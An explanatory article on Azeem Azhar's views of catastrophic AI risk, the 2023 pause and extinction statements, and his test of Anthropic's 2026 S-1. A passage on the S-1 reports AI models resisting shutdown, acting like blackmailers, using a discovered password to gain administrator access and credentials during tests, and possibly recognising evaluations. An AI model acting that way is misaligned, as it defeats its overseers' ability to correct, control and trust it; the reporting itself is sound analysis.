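# Azeem Azhar and Exponential View on catastrophic and existential AI risk

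## Who is Azeem Azhar, and which warnings about AI was he answering?

Azeem Azhar (born 1972) is a British technology analyst, investor and broadcaster. He founded Exponential View, a newsletter and podcast about how artificial intelligence, energy and other fast-moving technologies change economies and societies. In 2023, many of the best-known AI researchers signed two public appeals, one for a pause in training the largest AI systems and the other about the risk of human extinction. Azhar has commented on the dispute since then, including on the extinction warnings of September 2026. His readers include many of the people who fund and buy AI.

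### Career and public roles

Azhar studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and became a journalist in the 1990s. He covered technology for *The Guardian* and then joined *The Economist*, where he was the first internet correspondent, according to his Google Play author biography. He later held strategy and innovation jobs at the BBC and Reuters. In 2009 he founded PeerIndex, which applied machine learning to social media data to work out who influenced its clients' customers. Brandwatch, a larger firm in the same business, bought it in 2014.

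He started Exponential View in April 2015. His first book, *Exponential* (2021), published in the United States as *The Exponential Age*, is about what he calls the exponential gap, the distance between fast-changing technology and the slower institutions that must cope with it. A Bloomberg television series, *Exponentially*, came out in 2023. He is working on a second book, about the economy after AI has spread through it. He came to the subject through journalism and business rather than laboratory research.

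Two of Azhar's policy roles bear on AI risk, and both appear to be over, though some biographies still list one or the other. The first was on the board of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that studies how data and AI affect people and society. When the Ada Lovelace Institute (2019) announced his appointment in March of that year, Azhar called AI a technology that could transform the world and wanted its effects on social, economic and cultural systems explored and understood. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's centre for the study of existential risk and later signed the pause letter, was a fellow board member. Azhar still held the seat in May 2022, when a host at Cambridge introduced him in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). But the recruitment notice in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Oversight Board* sets a three-year term,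 renewable once, so a member who joined in March 2019 would have left by the spring of 2025.

The other role was at the World Economic Forum, which organises the Davos meetings and runs panels of about twenty experts called Global Future Councils. From April 2023 Azhar co-chaired the council on complex risks with Ngaire Woods, dean of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The World Economic Forum's *Global Future Council on the Future of Complex Risks* describes the council's brief as studying clusters of risk where AI, climate change, great-power rivalry and ageing populations meet, and how governments and risk managers could build the capacity to cope. The Manchester Prize's *Azeem Azhar* still lists this role as current, but the World Economic Forum's *Network of Global Future Councils* shows him co-chairing a different council in the 2025–2026 term, on next-generation computing, with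 Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. In November 2026, his World Economic Forum profile, *Azeem Azhar*, also listed fellowships at Stanford University and at Harvard Business School's AI institute.

### What Exponential View publishes, and for whom

The newsletter is part free and part paid. In September 2025 the home page of Exponential View carried a numbered Sunday edition (number 542 came out on the 21st), a Monday list of data points and longer essays. Azhar signed some of these pieces alone and others with colleagues such as Nathan Warren and Hannah Petrovic. Reletter, a database of newsletters, listed 1,031 issues in June 2026. The podcast has run since 2016, and the directory Play Podcasts counted 229 episodes by May 2026, with a median length of 41 minutes. Guests have included the former British prime minister Tony Blair, the investor Reid Hoffman and the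 historian Yuval Noah Harari, another signatory of the pause letter.

Audience figures for the newsletter depend on what is counted. The Cambridge introduction of May 2022 gave a figure of more than 200,000 readers. In a post of 14 May 2024, Exponential View (2024) reported 100,000 subscribers on the publishing platform Substack and nearly 200,000 more people who received it through LinkedIn. Corporate subscribers brought the total to around 300,000 mailboxes, though this doesn't show how many people read it. By June 2026, the newsletter had more than 155,000 subscribers on Substack alone.

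In April 2026, Azhar and his colleague Marija described Exponential View to subscribers as "a research studio, not a newsroom" (Azeem and Marija, 2026, *Where we're taking Exponential View next*). They promised synthesis and frameworks to a membership that, they wrote, includes "some of the world's most consequential decision-makers". They also announced their first executive editor, Greg Williams, who had run *WIRED UK* for close to a decade, to do a job the two of them had shared until then. The change makes bylines more important from that month on for establishing what Azhar himself thinks.

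### His investments

Azhar invests in the kind of company he writes about. According to The Org's *Azeem Azhar*, a business directory profile, he has invested in more than 50 technology start-ups since 1999, and AI is among his fields. Signal's *Investing Profile*, from an investor database, gives a range of $5,000 to $50,000 per investment and names seven start-ups besides PeerIndex. Among them are Basis, which builds AI software for accountants and raised $34 million from all its backers in December 2024; Wordware, an AI software company that raised $30 million a month earlier; and Cosmic Robotics, which raised $4 million in April 2025. The list includes no frontier laboratory, meaning a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains the most capable general models. This is weak evidence that he has no stake in one, because the list omits most of his investments and he did not draw it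 up as a disclosure.

He has also worked as a paid adviser. In 2019 he was senior adviser on AI to a top technology executive at the consultancy Accenture, and he advised the venture capital firm Kindred Capital and several start-ups. SXSW London's speaker biography, *Azeem Azhar*, lists Goldman Sachs and Salesforce among the companies he has advised or addressed.

So Azhar gains, in a modest and spread-out way, when businesses adopt AI, and his newsletter sells analysis to people with much larger sums at stake. This is a reason to look closely at what he recommends when acting on a danger would be against AI companies' interests, though it doesn't show that money has shaped his view of extinction risk.

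### The pause letter

The earlier of the two warnings came on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

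The main reason the signatories gave was that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control", while nobody was planning for the results with matching care. They proposed that powerful systems be developed only once there is good reason to be confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, with more confidence required as the possible effects grow. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and said that point had arrived.

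The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to use the pause to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors checking that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. They made more requests of governments: new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They cited human cloning and eugenics, among other cases, as proof that societies can hold back a technology.

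The letter warned of dangers of very different sizes. Its signatories asked whether to let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth" and whether to automate away all the jobs. Disinformation and job losses, like bias and fraud, are *present harms*, which AI systems already cause or could cause soon. The signatories also asked whether to build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". That is an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, though the word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The first footnote cites both a well-known critique of the everyday harms of language models and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of concern about existential risk. Because the letter raised both kinds of danger, people who disagreed about which mattered could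 sign it.

By 5 May 2023 the institute had counted 27,565 signatures. Prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Elon Musk; and Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple.

### The extinction statement

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which avoided that ambiguity: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The center said it wanted to make the most severe risks easier to talk about, and to let experts who took them seriously see how many others did too.

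*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths or the failure of critical systems, that may stop short of extinction. Pandemics and nuclear war are the usual examples, but AI could also cause such harm. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed ten million people, the result would be catastrophic but not existential. The distinction matters for policy because a person can think extinction is far-fetched and still want strict controls on what AI systems can help people do.

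Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern neural networks, signed the statement, as did Bengio, Russell and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of those three laboratory heads is among the prominent signatories of the pause letter, probably in large part because it would have obliged their companies to stop work for half a year, whereas the statement ranks a danger without specifying what anyone should do about it. The statement also gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could sign it, as could someone who thought extinction likely.

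### What a signature meant

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contacted people who had signed the pause letter because they doubted that the signatories were the single bloc press coverage tended to portray. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. Thirty-seven people contributed. The students spoke with 21 signatories in person or by call, and others filled in written forms.

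Almost none of the group had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed the letter, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it raise. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, and the task was to deal with the clear and present danger. The group worried mostly about more immediate problems: disinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, better phishing emails, job losses, and the concentration of power in a few companies. The concerns of Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, ranged from scams to the possibility that someone would use AI to make toxic agents and kill large numbers of people.

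Some signed to give companies a public reason to be cautious despite competitive pressure. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, and others wanted to reach the general public. All the signatories who replied agreed that AI development was moving too fast. A minority also worried about existential risk. James Koppel, a software researcher, held that if powerful AI had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind, nobody should build it.

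Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge most of the study's limits. The sample is very small and tilted towards MIT, about three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and they give no count for "a large majority". The study therefore cannot show what share of all the signatories feared extinction. It does establish that some early and expert signatories did not, so the letter's signature total cannot be used as a count of people who expected AI to end humanity. The finding does not apply to the extinction statement, whose signatories endorsed only a sentence about extinction.

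Most of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec heard from wanted the field to slow down, but they did not predict doom and were excited by much of what AI might achieve. Two labels from the debate that followed the pause letter, *doomer* and *accelerationist*, therefore fit them badly. *Doomer* is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity. Critics apply it to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who signed the letter and in 2025 co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An *accelerationist* thinks AI should advance as fast as possible and that delay does more harm than good. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for this in an October 2023 manifesto, saying that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

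## How did Azhar respond to the 2023 warnings, and how does he weigh present harms against catastrophe?

Azhar's position in this dispute is hard to determine. There is no known comment by him on the pause letter or the extinction statement, no known estimate of how likely he thinks extinction is, and no known record of whether he signed. Knowing whether he signed would reveal little about his views, since people leave letters unsigned for many reasons and the pause letter's signatories disagreed widely with one another. The best evidence of his position comes from the theory in his 2021 book and from interviews that were mostly about other subjects.

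### The exponential gap

Azhar's *Exponential* is about four fields in which costs have fallen quickly for a long time: computing, energy, biology and manufacturing. He calls a technology exponential if it improves by more than 10% a year, at roughly constant cost, for several decades. Because the gains compound, a technology improving by 10% a year becomes twice as good in a little over seven years and about seventeen times better after thirty. Institutions, which for Azhar include laws, organisations, habits and unwritten norms, change in smaller steps. This opens what he calls the "exponential gap" between technology and institutions. He uses it to explain why a few technology companies became so dominant, why employment law fits gig work badly, and why states struggle to defend themselves against cyberattacks and disinformation.

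The European Union's AI Act is a good example, though it came after he wrote the book. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, with rules that depended mainly on what an AI system was for, such as hiring or credit scoring. ChatGPT, which people can use for almost anything, came out nineteen months later, while legislators were still negotiating. They eventually added rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's draft had lacked. The Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its obligations were to start later.

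Speeding up institutions or slowing down the technology can narrow a gap like this. Suppose AI systems become twice as capable every year and a regulator takes four years to write a rule. When the rule takes effect, the systems will be sixteen times as capable as those it was designed for. If the regulator takes two years, they will be four times as capable. If it still takes four years but development pauses for six months, they will be about eleven times as capable. These numbers are invented, and capability has no agreed unit, but the example shows why someone worried about the gap might care more about reform than about a one-time pause, because reform would also speed up every later rule.

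But this isn't an argument against a pause, because the letter's signatories wanted to use the six months to write rules, and institutions that were already getting faster would have benefited most from the extra time.

Azhar's theory of the exponential gap is much less useful for judging whether people could lose control of an AI system. That depends on technical matters such as whether training gives a system goals its developers did not intend, and whether they could detect those goals in time to correct them. Even a regulator that can act within a week cannot require a reliable test for hidden goals if nobody knows how to run one. Institutions could also be far too slow to deal with fraud, or with people who use AI to design pathogens, even if AI systems turn out to be easy to control. Someone could therefore accept everything Azhar wrote about the gap and still consider the risk of extinction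 either high or negligible.

Catching up also can't protect against extinction, because institutions have usually caught up with a technology by learning from the damage it did. Aviation authorities, for example, investigate crashes and change the rules, which makes flying safer. This method can work for present harms and, after terrible losses, for many catastrophes, because people survive to learn from them. Nobody would survive extinction, so a person who took existential risk seriously would want safeguards in place before the danger appeared, and would not consider it enough to close the exponential gap afterwards.

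### The case for putting present harms first

One can argue for putting present harms first without ruling out extinction. On 30 May 2023, the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published a reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton. They accepted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made it more likely that a future system would "go rogue and wipe out humanity". But they were not convinced that reducing this risk was a global priority, which they thought should be urgent as well as important.

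One of their reasons was that reckless or malicious people are likely to do harm with AI well before AI does harm by itself. In the pathogen case, a person who wants to cause an outbreak might need an AI system's help only with the biology, whereas a rogue system would have to arrive at the aim without a human and then find some way to act in the physical world.

They also distrusted some of the people giving the warning. They argued that the greatest dangers from technology have come from those who control it and use it to gather wealth and power, and that the industry leaders who signed the statement were in the best position to do that. They thought the regulations these leaders proposed against future rogue systems would entrench their power further. This is a good reason for care in choosing which rules to adopt, but a conflict of interest does not make the statement false, and many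 signatories had no AI company to protect. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions ethicists, legal scholars and pandemic scientists among them.

In their reply, Lazar and colleagues argued that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. The researchers should have called for an end to these systems instead of trying to make them safe. Lazar and colleagues thought that most signatories in fact believed runaway AI was a way off and would take a scientific advance nobody could anticipate. In that case, they argued, harms that are already happening should come first, since governments can reduce them now without waiting for the advance. They also saw no reason to trust a society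 to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work on the AI it already has.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, answered this kind of objection on Twitter when the statement came out. He agreed that bias, misinformation, malicious use and cyberattacks were important too. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them.

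Government policy since then partly supports him. The executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and it also dealt with discrimination, fraud and the treatment of workers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act also covers both everyday uses and the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Some measures help with both. Independent testing before release, for example, could catch a system that is biased or one that gives useful advice on weapons. Still, ministers have limited time and funders have limited money, so they have to set priorities, and Hendrycks's answer is not much help with that. It also doesn't address the worry about company power.

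The dilemma leaves out a position that many worried people hold. They don't know when the danger will arrive, and they think preparing for it could take longer than the warning they will get, so they have reason to start early even if the danger is probably decades away. The head of a company who fears the technology also doesn't have to close the company down if he or she expects less careful rivals to carry on. Plenty of people find that excuse too convenient, but it is consistent with fearing the technology.

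The comparison also depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If AI has a 1% chance of killing eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, which is hard for any present harm to match. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number is 8,000, and present harms could easily take priority. Nobody has a reliable way to choose between those probabilities, which is a reason to prefer policies that make sense under both.

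The policies that Lazar and colleagues recommended mostly pass that test. They wanted institutions that would reduce the risks of existing systems and better prepare society for new ones. For dangers that have not yet appeared, they endorsed the precautionary principle, which means taking protective steps before the evidence of harm is complete. They wanted more influence for groups that had warned about AI's effects on society for years without much attention. They also wanted people to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating "god-like AI".

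### Where Azhar agrees and where he may differ

Azhar seems closest to Lazar and colleagues on who is responsible. In an interview with Singularity Radio, he said that "technology isn't neutral. It's always shaped and designed and fashioned by people." Lazar and colleagues similarly held that the future of AI is fundamentally within our collective control. Their call for better institutions also fits well with his idea of the exponential gap. When he joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, Azhar called for research close to the work they thought deserved more attention.

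None of this shows that people will keep control of AI systems. Developers shape a model by choosing its training data and methods, but even careful choices can produce behaviour they did not want.

Azhar probably disagrees with Lazar and colleagues about timing. They put present harms first partly because they thought runaway AI was a way off. According to a summary of an interview with Azhar, on the page for The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, he agrees with Sam Altman that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will likely arrive soon. AGI is, roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Someone who expects it soon can't assume that runaway AI is far off without explaining why AGI wouldn't bring it closer. AGI isn't the same as runaway AI, so Azhar's forecast doesn't commit him to expecting a catastrophe, but it gives him less reason to put off the question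 of catastrophic risk.

The rest of that conversation was about business and the economy. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, the host summarizes Azhar's core observation as a shift from an economy driven by things such as phones and oil to one that runs on AI and renewable energy. They also discussed why start-ups are likely to cause the real disruption, how companies are retraining their staff, and new ways of governing AI. Azhar seems to give most of his attention to AI's economic and social effects, judging by the subjects he returns to. This is only weak evidence of how he ranks the dangers, because a business analyst would write about jobs and companies even if he privately thought extinction was the bigger problem.

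### From 2025 to the slowdown calls of 2026

His emphasis was much the same in January 2025. Super Data Science interviewed him for the podcast episode *Exponential Views on AI and Humanity's Greatest Challenges* (2025), whose listed topics are AI as a force for good, its use against the environmental crisis, and a changing job market.

Public appeals became more ambitious. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so. The requirement for public support resembles the question about a democratic majority that Lazar and colleagues had asked two years earlier. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI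 companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

The argument reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the whole industry to slow down, and by that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented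 two days earlier, and Parekh sided with him.

Azhar is not known to have commented on the 2025 statement, the July letter or the slowdown calls, although he remarked on Anthropic that September.

The slowdown calls make the dilemma of 2023 look rather different. The company heads had not shut down their data centres, but they had now publicly backed going slower, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they thought the danger was remote. The suspicion about their power remains, because by Parekh's account the companies wanted the government to impose the slowdown on everyone, and such a rule could protect the firms already ahead.

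A slowdown would give institutions time, but checking that companies and countries were complying would require institutions that mostly do not exist yet. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks getting them to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Anyone who accepts Azhar's theory of the exponential gap has a reason to start building those institutions now, whether or not they want a slowdown.

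In November 2026, Azhar was still writing mainly about AI's effects on work, money and thinking. *Model Behavior* (Azhar and Swedback, 2026), an interview published by Substack, begins with questions he had taken up in Exponential View, including whether AI is making people dumb and whether a bubble is about to burst. Azhar has a team of AI agents but starts nearly every piece by hand, and the interview covers how his staff protect their independent thinking. He takes at least one present harm, the loss of independent thinking, seriously enough to change how he works.

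Between 2023 and late 2026, the public debate moved from calls for a six-month pause to calls for a ban on superintelligence and a government-enforced slowdown. Azhar continued to focus mainly on economics and institutions, and there is no sign that his view of extinction risk, whatever it is, changed with the debate.

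## What test did Azhar set for a company whose researchers warn of extinction?

In September 2026 Azhar proposed a test of whether Anthropic really believed that AI could cause human extinction. He was responding to the public argument that Jacob Coxon's resignation from the company had set off.

### The resignation and the 10% estimate

Coxon, who was 27, announced on Tuesday 8 September that he had left. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces posts in which he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives choose their words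 to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private.

Coxon thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they trusted no rival to be as careful. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that it would cut corners later, under pressure. His accusation was therefore largely a prediction, and a commentary in Fortune (2026) found it light on details.

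Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), quickly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* also reports his view that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

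Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement and covers a longer period than Coxon's claim about the end of the decade. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Hubinger also stressed that the risk from current models was low. He was worried about the superintelligence that recursive self-improvement might produce.

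### Azhar's reply

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Azhar, who had earlier interviewed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tweeted, "If Anthropic is intellectually honest; then this risk better appear on their S-1," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He called its inclusion in the S-1, the filing required for the sale, "the best test" of whether the company seriously believed in the risk.

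Azhar gave no estimate of his own. Someone who shared Hubinger's fear could have proposed the same test, and so could someone who thought the fear was absurd and expected Anthropic to drop it once money was involved. Others had the same idea that week. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock risk factor, which began by warning investors that there was no guarantee the company's products would not cause civilization to collapse.

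### Why an S-1 might be a better guide than a post

An S-1 is the registration document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, before selling shares to the public. It describes the business, its finances and its risks. *Risk Factors*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that Item 105(a) of Regulation S-K calls for the material factors that make the offering speculative or risky. SEC staff read the drafts and send comments. Risk factors are among the sections they commonly comment on, according to Pinedo and Thomas (2021), two lawyers at Mayer Brown.

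Under US Supreme Court decisions, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter. An unlikely danger can therefore be material if it is serious enough.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the S-1 misstated a material fact, or omitted one that was required or needed to keep the rest from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. If an AI accident killed thousands of people and Anthropic's shares collapsed, investors would search the S-1 for a warning. After an extinction nobody would be left to bring a case, so investors could sue over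 an undisclosed existential risk only if the same omission had also hidden the risk of a smaller disaster, and that disaster happened.

A post on social media goes through no such process. Fraud law covers a company's statements there, but investors generally have to prove that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. A researcher giving a personal opinion is even less likely to be liable to shareholders. A warning in an S-1 also comes from the company itself, in a document that investors are supposed to read before buying, and regulators and injured people can cite it against the company for years. A company that repeats an alarming claim in an S-1 therefore seems to take a risk that it doesn't take on social media.

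### What Anthropic told investors

The filing had been under way for months when Azhar made his remark. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Reuters reviewed a later version in September, and the public filing came on 26 October. Both versions mentioned the risk of extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that this concern existed "within our organization".

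The company also said such harm could come from people misusing or weaponising its models, or from increasingly autonomous systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic's models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including its safety research. If a model behaved badly in that work, it could introduce flaws into the training of later models, and Anthropic might end up with systems operating outside its intended controls. The company added that a catastrophic incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover.

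Some of the disclosures describe past events. AI models, including Anthropic's own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that four of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

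Anthropic also acknowledged that models may be aware when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). It also said that capabilities could advance faster than it could develop and implement matching safety measures.

In the September version, risk factors took up roughly 80 of the 261 pages in the main body. SpaceX, the parent of the AI company xAI, had used about 38 of 277. The difference is large, but it is a poor measure of concern about extinction because Anthropic's pages also cover its dispute with the Pentagon, its enormous commitments to buy computing power, and many ordinary business risks.

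Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, read the same document as an attempt to make the danger sound smaller. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as possible. In his reading, the core of its plan is the recursive self-improvement that Coxon resigned over, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without it.

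Anthropic passed the test as Azhar's tweet worded it, because the risk appears in its disclosure. The result is much less clear if the test was whether the company would tell investors what Hubinger had told the public. Hubinger gave a probability and said there was no plan, while the disclosure's "could pose" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

Azhar is not known to have said whether he thought Anthropic had passed, though he did write about its S-1 filing. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), published the day after the filing became public, concluded that Anthropic "is no longer a lab" but a business that could become reliably profitable. He thought the S-1 should finally settle the question "is AI real?", by which he meant whether there was a sound business in it. Three weeks later, *What Anthropic is really listing* (Azhar, 2026) argued that AI companies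 might be able to take a permanent tithe from the economy, with Anthropic best placed to do so. These subjects fit his usual emphasis on economics, and one would expect them from an analyst whose company had recently launched a newsletter for professional investors.

### How much the result proves

A warning in an S-1 is weak evidence that the company believes it, because the law punishes omitted warnings far more than excessive ones. Lawyers tell clients to list remote dangers to protect against later lawsuits, and Cooley (2025) counts understated or missing risk disclosures among the common mistakes in these filings. The statement that AI "could" pose existential risks would also be very hard to disprove. A company whose leaders privately thought extinction was a fantasy could safely make it.

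Hubinger's post made Anthropic even more likely to include the warning in its filing, whatever its leaders believed. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that if the company underplayed the risk, the head of its alignment science team would be on the record contradicting the filing. A lawyer would want to avoid that contradiction. The uproar that prompted Azhar's test may therefore have made it easier to pass. Comparing the filing with the June draft would help to show whether the warning was there before the uproar.

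Azhar's test could provide much stronger evidence against Anthropic's sincerity than for it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic's leaders believe the warnings and that they don't. Suppose also that leaders who believed them would include the risk 95% of the time, and that leaders who didn't would still include it 80% of the time on legal advice. Finding the risk in the S-1 then raises the chance of sincere belief from 50% to only 54%, while its absence would have lowered the chance to 20%.

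Even an omission might have had an innocent explanation. Risk factors warn investors that they might lose money, and extinction would destroy every other investment along with Anthropic's shares. A lawyer could therefore argue that the danger has no bearing on whether to buy these particular shares, and leave it out even if the company's leaders were terrified of it. According to The State of AI, competent securities lawyers could defend either view. If such legal caution led sincere leaders to omit the risk 15% of the time instead of 5%, its absence in the example would lower the chance that Anthropic's leaders believed in it only to 43%. The argument for omission is much weaker for a catastrophe that leaves survivors, since lawsuits, new regulation and uninsured losses could ruin Anthropic while other companies carried on.

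An S-1 also doesn't necessarily show what a company's researchers believe, because executives, lawyers and bankers negotiate the text and no researcher has to agree with it. Hubinger could be sincere even if the company's directors thought he was wrong. By acknowledging the concern "within our organization", Anthropic told investors that some of its people were worried without saying how many, or how worried the company as a whole was.

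It is also not clear that the warning hurt Anthropic. The company raised $81.3 billion when its shares began trading on 19 November, and they closed the first day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Nobody knows what the price would have been without the warning, and investors had already heard it in September. But if a warning does a company little harm, insincere companies can issue it too, so it does not show which companies are sincere. It may soon become even less useful for telling them apart, because OpenAI is preparing its own share sale and the phrase could easily become standard wording, as the title of Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* suggests.

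### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Azhar's doubt about Anthropic's sincerity has a long history. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that well before Coxon resigned, critics had accused the company of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are dangerous. In September, critics said that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour the companies already in the lead. Many people thought Hubinger's post was either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing.

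Coxon had expected this, and wrote in his original post that it was "not a marketing stunt". More convincingly, he told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation, because he had left after four months and his equity would only have begun to vest at six. Since he gave up shares in a company about to go public, it is hard to believe that he was trying to profit from Anthropic. He still held equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility would be an odd way to promote it.

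We can infer little from his sacrifice about the colleagues who stayed, or about the company. Better evidence about them is that the warnings predate the share sale. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. Those researchers had no common interest in Anthropic's share price. Their estimates may still be wrong, but they are difficult to explain as promotion for a share sale in 2026.

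A sincere warning can still be good marketing. Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI, so a reputation for taking danger seriously is part of what it sells. The company's sacrifices for safety would be a harder test than its written statements. In one July week that Anthropic sampled, it used roughly 6% of its research computing power for safety work, according to The Straits Times. The prospectus that Reuters reviewed gave no figure for spending on safety research.

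## How has Exponential View presented the cases for alarm and for acceleration?

Azhar interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on television three years before he set his test for the company. The interview was part of *Exponentially*, a series of eight weekly episodes that Azhar made with Bloomberg Originals, outside his newsletter. The series began on 6 September 2023, less than six months after the pause letter. *Introducing Exponentially with Azeem Azhar* lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Vinod Khosla among the guests.

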